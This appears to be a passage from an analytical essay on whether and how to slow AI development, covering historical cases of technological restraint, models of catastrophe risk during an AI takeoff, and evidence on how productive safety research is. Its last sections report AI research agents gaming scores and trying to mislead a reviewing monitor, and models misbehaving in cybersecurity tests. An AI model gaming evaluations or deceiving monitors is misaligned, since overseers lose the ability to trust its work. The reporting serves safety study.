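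Drago gives individual choices a much larger role. He argues that AI is decades ahead of where ordinary market forces would have put it, because Google published its work on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and because donors who expected no return funded OpenAI at the start. Nobody can rerun history to check this, but if Dafoe is right about cheap compute, the lead is probably smaller, since other people would have found the same methods once they could afford to try them.

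Even if Drago is right, slowing a technology down is harder than speeding it up. A single determined funder can bring it forward to the start of its window, but delaying it to the end requires restraint from everyone who could build it. Supporters of a one-year delay therefore need a way to get all of those builders to hold back, though they don't need the window to be very wide.

### Changing the order and the form

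Drago's main hope is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. He notes that protective technologies don't have to wait for more dangerous ones to appear. His chief example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels once had no good substitute, but governments paid for wind and solar power long before either could compete, and costs fell as production grew. He wants investors to do the same for AI that helps people complete tasks, and to start now, while ordinary people are still valuable customers for it. If automation takes enough of their jobs, that market could shrink before the tools can compete.

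The example is a good answer to the claim that nobody can change the order in which technologies develop. It is a weaker model for AI policy, because the subsidies took decades to work and aimed for cheaper clean electricity, a goal people could define in advance. Nobody knows whether assistive AI can compete with full automation in the long run, and Drago says he can't guarantee it.

Dafoe considers the idea very important but doubts that people can apply it often. A planner has to find two feasible paths, one of which nobody is already pursuing, and then predict which will turn out better. Companies would pay a lot to know even one feasible next step. The easiest cases are safety devices for a technology that people can already foresee. In principle, an engineer could have designed seat belts before cars existed. Dafoe notes that the whole field of AI safety rests on the same hope that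 people can design safety measures in advance.

Drago also objects that Mechanize's position is unfalsifiable, because whether people build a technology determines whether its advantage counts as decisive. The objection is fair, but a historian could test the claim by estimating each technology's value from what people knew at the time, and only then checking whether they built it. Neither Drago nor Barnett and colleagues do this, and both choose examples whose outcomes they already know.

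Others accept that AI is coming but dispute what follows from that. *Water Above the Ocean*, which shares much of Mechanize's determinism, argues from the example of Britain's colonies. Britain was too small to keep its empire forever, so independence was coming in any case. But it came slowly and peacefully in Canada and Australia, while in India it displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The essay acknowledges that slowing AI would lead to deaths, for instance if self-driving cars arrive later, and it opposes the United States stopping alone.

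*Human agency at stake* agrees with Mechanize that full automation will come, but argues that people can still choose where, how fast and for whose benefit to use it. It notes that Cornelius Drebbel built the first navigable submarine in 1620, but that navies did not use underwater vessels in combat for almost two centuries. Navies lacked the technology for propulsion and life support; they did not choose to wait. The example still shows how long a working device can take to affect the world.

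Most of this disagreement is about outcomes that an intervention does not need to change. Mechanize's arguments count heavily against a plan that requires humanity never to build advanced AI, but much less against a plan to change when it arrives by a few years, which Barnett and colleagues accept may be possible.

### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has collected cases in which people passed over valuable technologies. Her essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) mentions human cloning, geoengineering, gene drives and some genetic experiments that biologists themselves suspended in the 1970s. Another of her examples is vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s.

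Grace also questions whether the incentive to build advanced AI is irresistible. A developer has a strong reason to build an AI system that it can control and sell, but no selfish reason to build one that will probably kill everyone, including its own staff. The incentive therefore depends on how dangerous developers believe the system to be, and evidence or persuasion could weaken it without any law. Evidence and persuasion are less effective if each developer thinks the danger is moderate, or that it would handle the technology more safely than its rivals.

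In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built many strategically promising technologies, including some that contemporaries thought inevitable. He counted about 160 candidate cases, though he cautioned that many needed much more analysis.

A long list of restrained technologies is enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens. It can't show how often restraint succeeds, because that would also require a list of the technologies people tried and failed to hold back. The list may also include technologies that nobody held back. For example, poor batteries may be enough to explain why electric cars lost to petrol cars early in the twentieth century, without any role for fashion or prejudice. Each case needs a closer look at what stopped the technology, for how long, and whether the technology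 was as valuable as AI could be.

#### Guns in Japan

Dafoe's main case, which he described to 80,000 Hours, is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who held power from the early seventeenth century. Japanese armies had firearms and cannon when the period began. The government then gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. In Dafoe's account, the country lost the technology altogether. Other historians think this overstates the loss, since farmers kept guns to protect their crops and some lords kept stocks of weapons, but Japan did fall far behind Europe.

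The restraint lasted roughly 200 years. The rulers wanted a society with samurai at the top, and they could enforce the restraint because the weapon makers were few and under central control. The sea also protected them. A state on the open plains of Asia could hardly have neglected its weapons for so long.

In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with steamships and demonstrated the damage their guns could do on shore. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new Japanese government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Within several decades Japan was strong enough to contest control of Asia with Britain and the United States.

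Japan's restraint on guns is hard for Mechanize to explain, because guns offered the kind of military advantage that supposedly makes restraint impossible. But the advantage meant little while no enemy could reach Japan, and the restraint ended when one did. Military AI could be at least as valuable as guns were, and distance doesn't protect the countries that build it from one another. The case therefore supports long restraint only where a government controls the builders and outsiders pose no threat. A delay of a year or two would require less, since outsiders would only have to stay behind for that long.

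#### Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power is a more doubtful example of successful restraint. American regulators approved no construction of new power reactors between 1978 and 2012. Protests, safety rules and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island all contributed. But utilities had begun cancelling orders before the accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and reactors cost more than planned. Researchers still disagree about how much of that cost came from regulation. If the main cause was weak demand, the case is little evidence that deliberate restraint works.

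The three-decade halt in nuclear power also mainly affected new construction, and mainly in some countries. Existing reactors still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, and France built most of its large fleet while American utilities stopped ordering reactors.

Barnett and colleagues explain the case by the availability of substitutes. Americans who gave up a new reactor could burn coal or gas and get the same electricity at a similar price. The US Navy's behaviour supports this explanation. The Navy kept building nuclear submarines throughout, because no other power source lets a submarine stay under water for months.

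By this standard AI should be harder to hold back than nuclear power, because a sufficiently capable system could do work for which no substitute exists. But a one-year delay gives up only the difference between this year's systems and next year's, and the value of that difference varies greatly between users. This year's systems would be an adequate substitute for many customers, but not for a government that fears a rival with better cyber weapons.

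#### Human cloning

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like an exception, but argue that it is too early to judge. Scientists have been able to clone people for only about one human generation, and a cloned child takes decades to grow up, so a country that cloned its best scientists would wait a long time for any advantage. A slow return does make restraint easier. AI offers returns within months, so the comparison with cloning makes AI look easier to restrain than it is.

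But one generation would be a long pause. If governments held back the most capable AI for twenty-five years and then gave up, Mechanize could still say that the technology was inevitable, but safety researchers would have had twenty-five more years to work on safety. The case is weak evidence that humanity could renounce AI, and somewhat better evidence that a widely shared moral objection can hold back a feasible technology for decades when nobody expects a quick profit.

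### How long a difference lasts

Even if a government manages to slow AI, the delay may not last. Economies sometimes recover almost fully from huge shocks. Dafoe points out that Germany and Japan, devastated in the Second World War, returned to their pre-war growth paths within about a decade. If AI development recovers in the same way, developers will work faster once a cap ends, and a one-year delay will shrink to a few months.

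Evidence on laws is more encouraging. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared ballot measures in US states that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. Because the votes were close, the two groups should have been otherwise similar, so later differences between them probably come from the vote itself. He found that the measures that passed were still much more likely to be in force decades later. Voters and legislators rarely reversed the decision, and they often didn't return to proposals that had lost.

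That suggests a narrow victory for an AI law could matter for a long time. But a law can remain in force after it stops having any effect. A cap on compute might last forty years even if better algorithms made it irrelevant in five. Ballot measures also concern matters such as taxes and voting rules, which change more slowly than AI. A temporary pause ends by design, so the persistence of laws does not help it unless the pause leaves something else behind.

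The philosopher Christian Tarsney offers a simple way to calculate how effects fade. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) he considers an attempt to put the world into one state rather than another. Later events, unconnected with the attempt, may put the world into one of those states regardless of what anyone did before. If these events arrive at a steady rate *r* per year, the probability that the original attempt still makes a difference after *t* years is

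e^(−*rt*).

Tarsney uses the model to ask whether anyone can predictably affect the very distant future, but it applies to short periods too. Suppose a cap delays AI by twelve months, and some later event, such as a new algorithm or another government's crash programme, could wipe out the whole delay at once. The expected remaining delay depends heavily on how often such events happen. The rates below are illustrations, not estimates.

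| Rate of cancelling events | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a year | 10.9 months | 9.3 months | 7.3 months |
| 0.2 a year | 8.0 months | 4.4 months | 1.6 months |
| 0.5 a year | 4.4 months | 1.0 month | 0.1 months |

At the highest rate, a delay that a government secures two years before the most dangerous systems appear shrinks to little more than a third of its original length by the time it is needed. In the earlier example of a cap, with one point of harm, this would reduce the expected gain from 1.5 percentage points to about 0.4, if the benefit shrinks in proportion to the delay. At the lowest rate, the loss would be small. A government that expects fast cancellation would do better to save its delay for the period when it matters most.

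The assumption of a steady rate is questionable. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that institutions and values are often easy to change when they are new and hard to change later. His examples include the US Constitution, which was written in about four months and gained eleven amendments in its first six years or so, but only one in the past fifty. Where this pattern holds, the risk of cancellation falls over time, and a rule that survives its first few years may last far longer than Tarsney's constant-rate formula predicts.

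Economists call a process path dependent when early events keep shaping later ones after the reasons for the early events have gone. MacAskill thinks path dependence affects moral values as well as laws. He argues that the abolition of slavery owed much to a particular campaign and might not have happened without it, or not for a very long time. He worries that advanced AI could make permanent whatever values are dominant when it arrives, because AI systems, unlike human rulers, need not die or change their values.

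Dafoe is more sceptical that early choices have lasting effects on technology itself. He grants that it is hard to give a city a dense centre once it has spread out around the car, but he suspects that people exaggerate many claims of this kind. Better early funding might not have made electric cars or wind power succeed much sooner, because the alternatives were cheaper at the time. If he is right, early choices about which AI methods to fund will matter less than those about who controls the results.

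Path dependence implies that a one-year delay could have lasting effects through what people do with the year, but that the later date itself matters little. A government might set up an inspectorate that later governments keep, or developers might adopt a safer design that everyone then copies. If people did nothing useful with the year, the same systems would arrive twelve months later in the same conditions.

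A delay only has to last until the most dangerous period, whose outcome may be permanent, as an irreversible loss of human control would be. A one-year delay at the right moment could therefore prevent a catastrophe even if developers made up the lost time within a decade. At the wrong moment, it might prevent nothing, even if it permanently pushed back every later development.

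## What a delay does to the risk of catastrophe

Suppose a government slows AI development by a year, and nothing cancels the delay before the most dangerous period. Whether this makes a catastrophe less likely depends on what people learn during the extra year and how dangerous existing AI systems are in the meantime. Researchers have built several models of this trade-off and disagree about how long to wait and when.

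### State hazard and step hazard

The models measure danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe in that period is

1 − e^(−*H*).

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard *H* of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. The gap between *H* and the probability widens as the hazard increases. A probability of 75% corresponds to *H* = 1.386, and halving *H* lowers the probability to 50%, not 37.5%.

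State hazard is the risk that accumulates over time while AI remains at a given level of capability. An AI system in use might turn against its developers on any day, so the risk grows the longer they use it. Step hazard is the risk added by each gain in capability, which arises because developers who train a stronger model don't yet know how it will behave. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long the advance takes.

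A delay adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless someone uses the time to make AI safer. In an invented example, today's system has a state hazard of 1% a month, and the step to the next system adds 0.2 to the cumulative hazard. A developer that takes the step after six months faces a total of 0.26, or a 23% chance of catastrophe. If it waits eighteen months without reducing the step hazard, the total is 0.38, or 32%. If research during the delay halved the step hazard, the chance would be 24%, still slightly higher than if the developer had taken the step after six months.

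*Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, draws the same distinction between danger that comes with time and danger that comes with progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this distinction to proposals for pacing AI and takes most of its numbers from one of them.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four ways to slow American developers. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve outside customers. A government could impose it with almost no preparation, but companies might stockpile training data, and their staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

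Another option is to require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to customers and to safety research, as described earlier. Regulators would start the safety share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies secretly used all of it for capability research. They would raise it once the published results showed real progress on safety, and adjust both shares as they measured how fast capabilities were growing.

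Alternatively, companies could wait some time, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it in their research. This lag slows development most when models are improving fastest. It also delays a model's first chance to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

The fourth option is a cap on assessed risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would forbid any company to exceed, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Unlike a compute limit, this would give a company a reason to withdraw a model it caught misbehaving. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option if governments carry it out well. But the cap depends on subjective estimates, which companies would press the assessors to lower. A hostile government could also use the estimates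 to punish a company it disliked.

The proposal assumes, "for the sake of example", that the takeoff period at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. In this example, a risk cap could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the AI Futures Project takes the 40% to mean an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

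That average fits only if the takeoff period stays about as long as before. If three companies each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe per month, the cumulative hazard over 18 months is 0.54, which is a 42% chance of catastrophe. Over 30 months the hazard is 0.9, which is a 59% chance, so a cap on monthly risk limits the total risk only if the number of months is also limited.

### Gan's model of the takeoff period

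Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, follows a single frontier developer through the takeoff period. Capability, *F*, runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI outdoes top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. It grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*).

Here *K* is the developer's compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research, which is half when the developer goes at full speed. Because of the square root, four times as much compute only doubles the speed of research. The term φ(*F*) represents AI's contribution to its own development and rises tenfold over the eighteen months. Research therefore becomes 28 times as fast, and the developer covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

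Safety knowledge, *S*, grows at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = σ × *y*(*s*).

The safety yield, σ, is the knowledge that a month of safety research adds when it gets its usual 5% of compute. The multiplier *y*(*s*) adjusts this yield for any other share, *s*, and adding compute has quickly diminishing returns. A developer that moved all its compute into safety research would use 20 times as much as usual but learn only 2.74 times as fast. One that used none would still learn at half the usual speed, for example by studying the models it had already deployed.

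The hazard at any moment is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the state hazard and *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one.

Nobody has measured the safety yield in these units, so Gan works backwards from the example above. He represents the risk cap as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which compute stands still and safety research continues as usual. To bring the risk down from 75% to 40%, the yield would have to be 0.086 a month, meaning that each month of research removes about 8.3% of all later hazard. After a year, a fraction e^(−12 × 0.086) ≈ 0.36 of that hazard remains, which cuts the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds only 0.018, because the first models are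 not very dangerous, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

The 40% is an input to the model, so the model is not evidence that a pause would achieve it. The 75%, the 40% and the 18 months are all guesses, and the pause is a rough stand-in for a different policy. No number for hazard or safety yield comes from data about AI systems, and Gan says that the magnitudes are judgments, not estimates. His equations are useful for working out what other guesses would imply.

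The table below repeats his calculation for the same 12-month pause with weaker yields, and with a full-speed risk of 10%. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%.

| Safety yield per month | Risk after the pause, if 75% at full speed | Risk after the pause, if 10% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.086 | 40% | 3.8% |
| 0.0086 | 72% | 9.2% |
| 0 | 75.7% | 10.2% |

At the yield that Gan fits, the pause removes more than half of even a 10% risk. At a tenth of that yield, it removes three percentage points from the higher risk and less than one from the lower. At zero yield, it does slight harm.

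### Promising low risk and a short delay

A regulator that limits risk will probably want to limit the delay too, in case a rival takes the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Gan asks under what conditions a regulator could guarantee both to keep the hazard at or below a ceiling and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. His ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each.

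Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model of the period would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe would almost certainly happen within a month. This hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. If all compute went to safety research at the fitted yield, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take 17.2 months.

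The promise on delay leaves the developer 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. The yield of safety research could therefore be somewhat lower than the fitted yield, but not below 57% of it (17.2/30). Below that level, the developer would not learn enough to keep the promise even if it did nothing but safety research for all 30 months.

A real developer would also need compute to build the stronger models. Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay, in which the developer puts all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months and builds no stronger models. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research.

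This policy keeps both promises if the yield is at least 69% of the fitted value. The remaining chance of catastrophe is 8% at exactly 69% and 2% at the fitted value. If the yield is between 57% and 69% of the fitted value, the model does not show whether another policy would keep both promises.

Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value that AI services would have had over five years. A regulator that could rule out anything below the fitted yield could choose a milder version, with 7.5 months of learning, after which customers would get 39% of compute. They would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the remaining risk of catastrophe would be 8%.

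The policy also relies on compute growing as fast as before. Gan assumes that compute would grow at the same rate under any rule, but a company with nothing to sell for two and a half years would struggle to pay for new data centres. Lessons from early models must also still apply to much stronger ones. If half of the knowledge loses its value by the end of the takeoff period, learn-then-replay needs a yield about 7% above the fitted yield.

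### When safety research disappoints

Gan also compares the proposed rules with one another, setting each to delay development by up to a year. He splits the pause into two versions because a developer could use the freed compute for safety research or to serve customers. The numbers below are percentage-point changes in the probability of catastrophe, which is 75% at full speed.

| Rule | Fitted yield | A quarter of that yield | No yield |
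|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Pause, freed compute to safety research | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| Pause, all compute to customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Lag on models used for AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Ceiling on risk | −10.5 | +24.5 | not given |

The rules that do well put more compute into safety research early. The ceiling and the lag slow development mostly near the end, when each extra month with a very capable model is dangerous. If researchers learn little in those months, the delay adds more risk than their research removes.

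This nearly reverses the ranking of the AI Futures Project, which prefers a risk cap because more of the delay would come late, when it expects time to be worth more. In his main scenario, Gan assumes that a month of research yields as much at the beginning as at the end. When he lets the yield triple over the takeoff period, the ceiling cuts the risk by 65.0 points and the compute shares cut it by 63.2.

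The table probably undervalues a risk cap, because the developer in the model can respond only by slowing down and moving compute to safety research. A real company could also withdraw a dangerous model or choose a safer design. The cap was supposed to leave a 40% risk, but Gan's own version of it leaves 64.5% because the delay comes late instead of at the start. Even with this limitation in the model, the gap shows how much depends on the stand-in he used to fit the yield.

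### Pausing too late

The value of one more month of pause is the future hazard that the month's research removes, minus the hazard from using the current model during that month. At the start of the takeoff period, research removes about 0.119 (the fitted yield of 0.086 times a future hazard of 1.386) and the current model adds about 0.002, so the month reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.117. Another month has less value near the end, because little future hazard remains for research to reduce and the current model is at its most dangerous.

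At the fitted yield, a pause raises the risk if it begins after month 15.9 of the 18. This cutoff moves to month 16.7 if developers move their research compute to safety, and to month 14.8 if they give all their compute to customers. These dates assume that development resumes at the pace it would have had without the pause.

In Gan's model, a pause can lower the risk of catastrophe even if safety research produces nothing, as long as compute keeps growing during the pause. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard during the wait, but the developer then has more compute and passes through the later, more dangerous levels sooner, which removes 0.201. The risk falls by 4.7 points. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8, and starting it at month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points.

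The benefit of rushing after a pause depends on the assumption that each step is equally hazardous however fast it is taken. Gan cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner for the possibility that hazard instead rises more than proportionally with speed. Catching up could then make an early pause harmful too.

Waiting before pausing is best if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons lose their value. If research productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best time to start a year-long pause is month 9.2. Pausing then cuts the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. On these assumptions, a government would lose little by pausing too early.

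### Bostrom's case for a short wait

A delay also means more deaths if advanced AI would have saved lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people alive now. He leaves for later work the question of what would be best if future generations counted too.

He supposes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them an average of 1,400 more years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, which is more than 40.

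If people can wait for safer AI, they should accept much less risk. Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at launch by a constant percentage each year, while people continue to die at their usual rate. If that reduction is 10% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching immediately when the initial risk is 1% or 5%. It recommends waiting 8.1 months when the initial risk is 20%, 9.4 years when it is 50%, and 13.8 years when it is 80%.

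All these delays follow from one rule. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after it and *r* the rate at which risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and progress of 10% a year, which makes *r* about 0.105, this is 19%. At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points, and another year of waiting would reduce people's chance of living to benefit by about as much.

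| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The rate of progress determines how much risk people accept when they launch. The starting risk does not appear in the formula, but it affects how long they wait. If the risk falls by half each year, people who start at 50% and people who start at 80% both launch at 3.4%, with the second group launching less than nine months after the first. If it falls by only 1% a year, people who start at 50% should launch immediately and accept the full risk, because waiting would reduce it too slowly to be worthwhile.

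The death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, is too high for short delays. It spreads a 40-year life expectancy evenly over time, but about 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 0.8% of the population a year. If safety progresses by 10% a year, using the lower rate in the formula reduces the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6%. The difference would matter less over several decades, because the people alive today would grow older and die at a higher rate.

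Counting future generations changes the result much more. Extinction would then be far worse than a delay, and the main drawback of waiting would be the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance were 0.1% a year, a figure invented for illustration, the acceptable risk would fall to about 1%. With progress of 10% a year, someone who started at a 50% risk would wait about 38 years instead of 9.4.

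In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once developers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next twelve, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years before deploying the system. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then take their time deploying it.

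This pause comes at the stage when pausing is most dangerous in Gan's model. The two models differ so sharply because Bostrom assumes that all the danger from the new system comes at its launch, while in Gan's model the danger grows with every month that a capable system exists. Before launch, in Bostrom's model, people face only the ordinary risk of death, and developers can study the system without any state hazard from it. Bostrom also tries a version in which the death rate doubles once such systems are available, for instance because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons. For an initial risk of 20%, the best pause then shrinks from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

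### What a year has to buy

Research on economic growth offers a different reason for speed. An earlier paper by Aschenbrenner, as Bostrom summarises it, suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period and make long-run survival more likely, even if it raised the danger in the near term. This argument concerns technology in general, over much longer periods than an AI takeoff. It favours speed because a slowdown would postpone the wealth that pays for protection. In Gan's model, a slowdown increases protection by allowing more months of research.

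Carlsmith estimates that a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Counting deaths puts the break-even point near the top of that range. About 0.8% of the people alive would die during the extra year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, the delay must lower the chance of everyone dying by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many people as die because of it.

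If the risk at full speed is 75%, a year's pause passes this test even if safety research yields only a tenth of what Gan fits, because the pause lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points. If the risk at full speed is 10%, a pause with the same weak yield lowers it by just under 0.8 points and roughly breaks even. So someone who thinks AI is only moderately dangerous can still favour the delay, provided that safety research is at least about a tenth as productive as Gan's fit implies.

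## How much protection safety research buys

How much a delay helps in Gan's model depends heavily on the safety yield, for which there is only indirect evidence.

### Why the yield is hard to measure

No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers cannot measure the protection from safety research by comparing how often catastrophes happen with and without it. Three years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a hazard above about 8% a month. In Gan's scenario, the first models of the takeoff period have a hazard of about 0.2% a month. Ruling out a rate that low would take more than a century without a catastrophe, and telling whether research had halved it would take even longer.

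*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can safely put an advanced AI system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Developers instead test its honesty, study deliberately flawed models or examine its internal workings, and then judge what the results imply about how it would behave there. The results are also hard to combine. Three tests that each miss a dangerous model one time in ten would all miss it only one time in a thousand if their errors were independent, but they could all miss it as often as one time in ten if they fail in the same cases.

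A stronger model may misbehave less often because of safety research or because it understands instructions better. It may also do more damage when it does misbehave, and it may help researchers work faster. Gan separates these effects by holding the danger at each level of capability fixed while varying the yield, but nobody can do that with real models.

### Automated safety research

Some numbers exist on the productivity of alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small open models, one at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), unsupported claims, and compliance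 with disguised harmful requests.

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could then study the other agents' results and try again. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed, combined over three to five benchmarks. A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and methods that copied answers from a stronger model.

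Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten faults, they also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned to pass particular tests. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. Taking the best of so many attempts also inflates the agents' result, since some high scores are luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that agents could search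 for promising methods and people could refine them, rather than as a direct contest. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

The agents' best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. The difference looks larger in Anthropic's summary, where the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the human methods 20%, because the human figure is the average of six proposals.

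These scores don't translate directly into a safety yield. Even if closing 85% of a gap removed 85% of the hazard that the tests cover, the protection would depend on how much of the total hazard they cover. The coverage figures below are invented, and the last column shows how many months of research at Gan's fitted yield would give the same protection.

| Share of hazard covered by the tests | Fall in total hazard | Equivalent months of research |
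|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 22 |
| 50% | 42.5% | 6.4 |
| 20% | 17% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 4.25% | 0.5 |

Two days of automated work could be worth anywhere from two weeks to almost two years of research, depending on how much of the hazard the tests cover, which nobody knows. If they cover 20%, perfect scores would remove only that 20%, which is worth 2.6 months.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that the approach will extend to the rest. Scores are easy to check, but deciding whether a stronger model is safe requires judgements that people may consistently get wrong. Training agents to produce research that people approve of would leave mainly the errors people fail to notice. Because the agents share their training, they might also repeat one another's mistakes. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but here the correction could come only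 after someone had deployed a dangerous system.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plan. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

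An earlier experiment, introduced in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), dealt with how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it, a problem closer to the control of superhuman AI. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, in five days and for $18,000, while human researchers recovered 23% in seven days. This problem also has a score that agents can improve by trial and error, and automated research is most likely to do well on such problems.

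### What successive models show

If safety research is productive, new models should behave better. Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing how the model performed in tests. Anthropic's 2026 cards show improvement with several reversals.

In February, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as its predecessor, although some kinds of misbehaviour increased. *Section 4a*, a summary of the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling the model its best aligned by a significant margin but probably also its riskiest. Both can be true, because if a model misbehaves half as often but does three times the damage each time, the expected harm rises by half.

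Anthropic reports that its June model, Claude Mythos 5, misbehaved about as little as Opus 4.8. In the summary of the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) first described the model's alignment risk as "low", then corrected this to "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reports the best results so far on the company's automated audit and again rates the risk "very low".

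Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low". The audit found slightly more misbehaviour than in Opus 5, but Anthropic attributes the new rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The new rating therefore partly corrects overconfidence in earlier ratings, and the risk itself may have changed less than the rating did.

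Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still rated the risk "low" in late September. Without its usual extra safeguards, that model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The rating stayed the same for Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi tentatively accepts that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, though he describes such assessments as gathering data and then going by "vibes".

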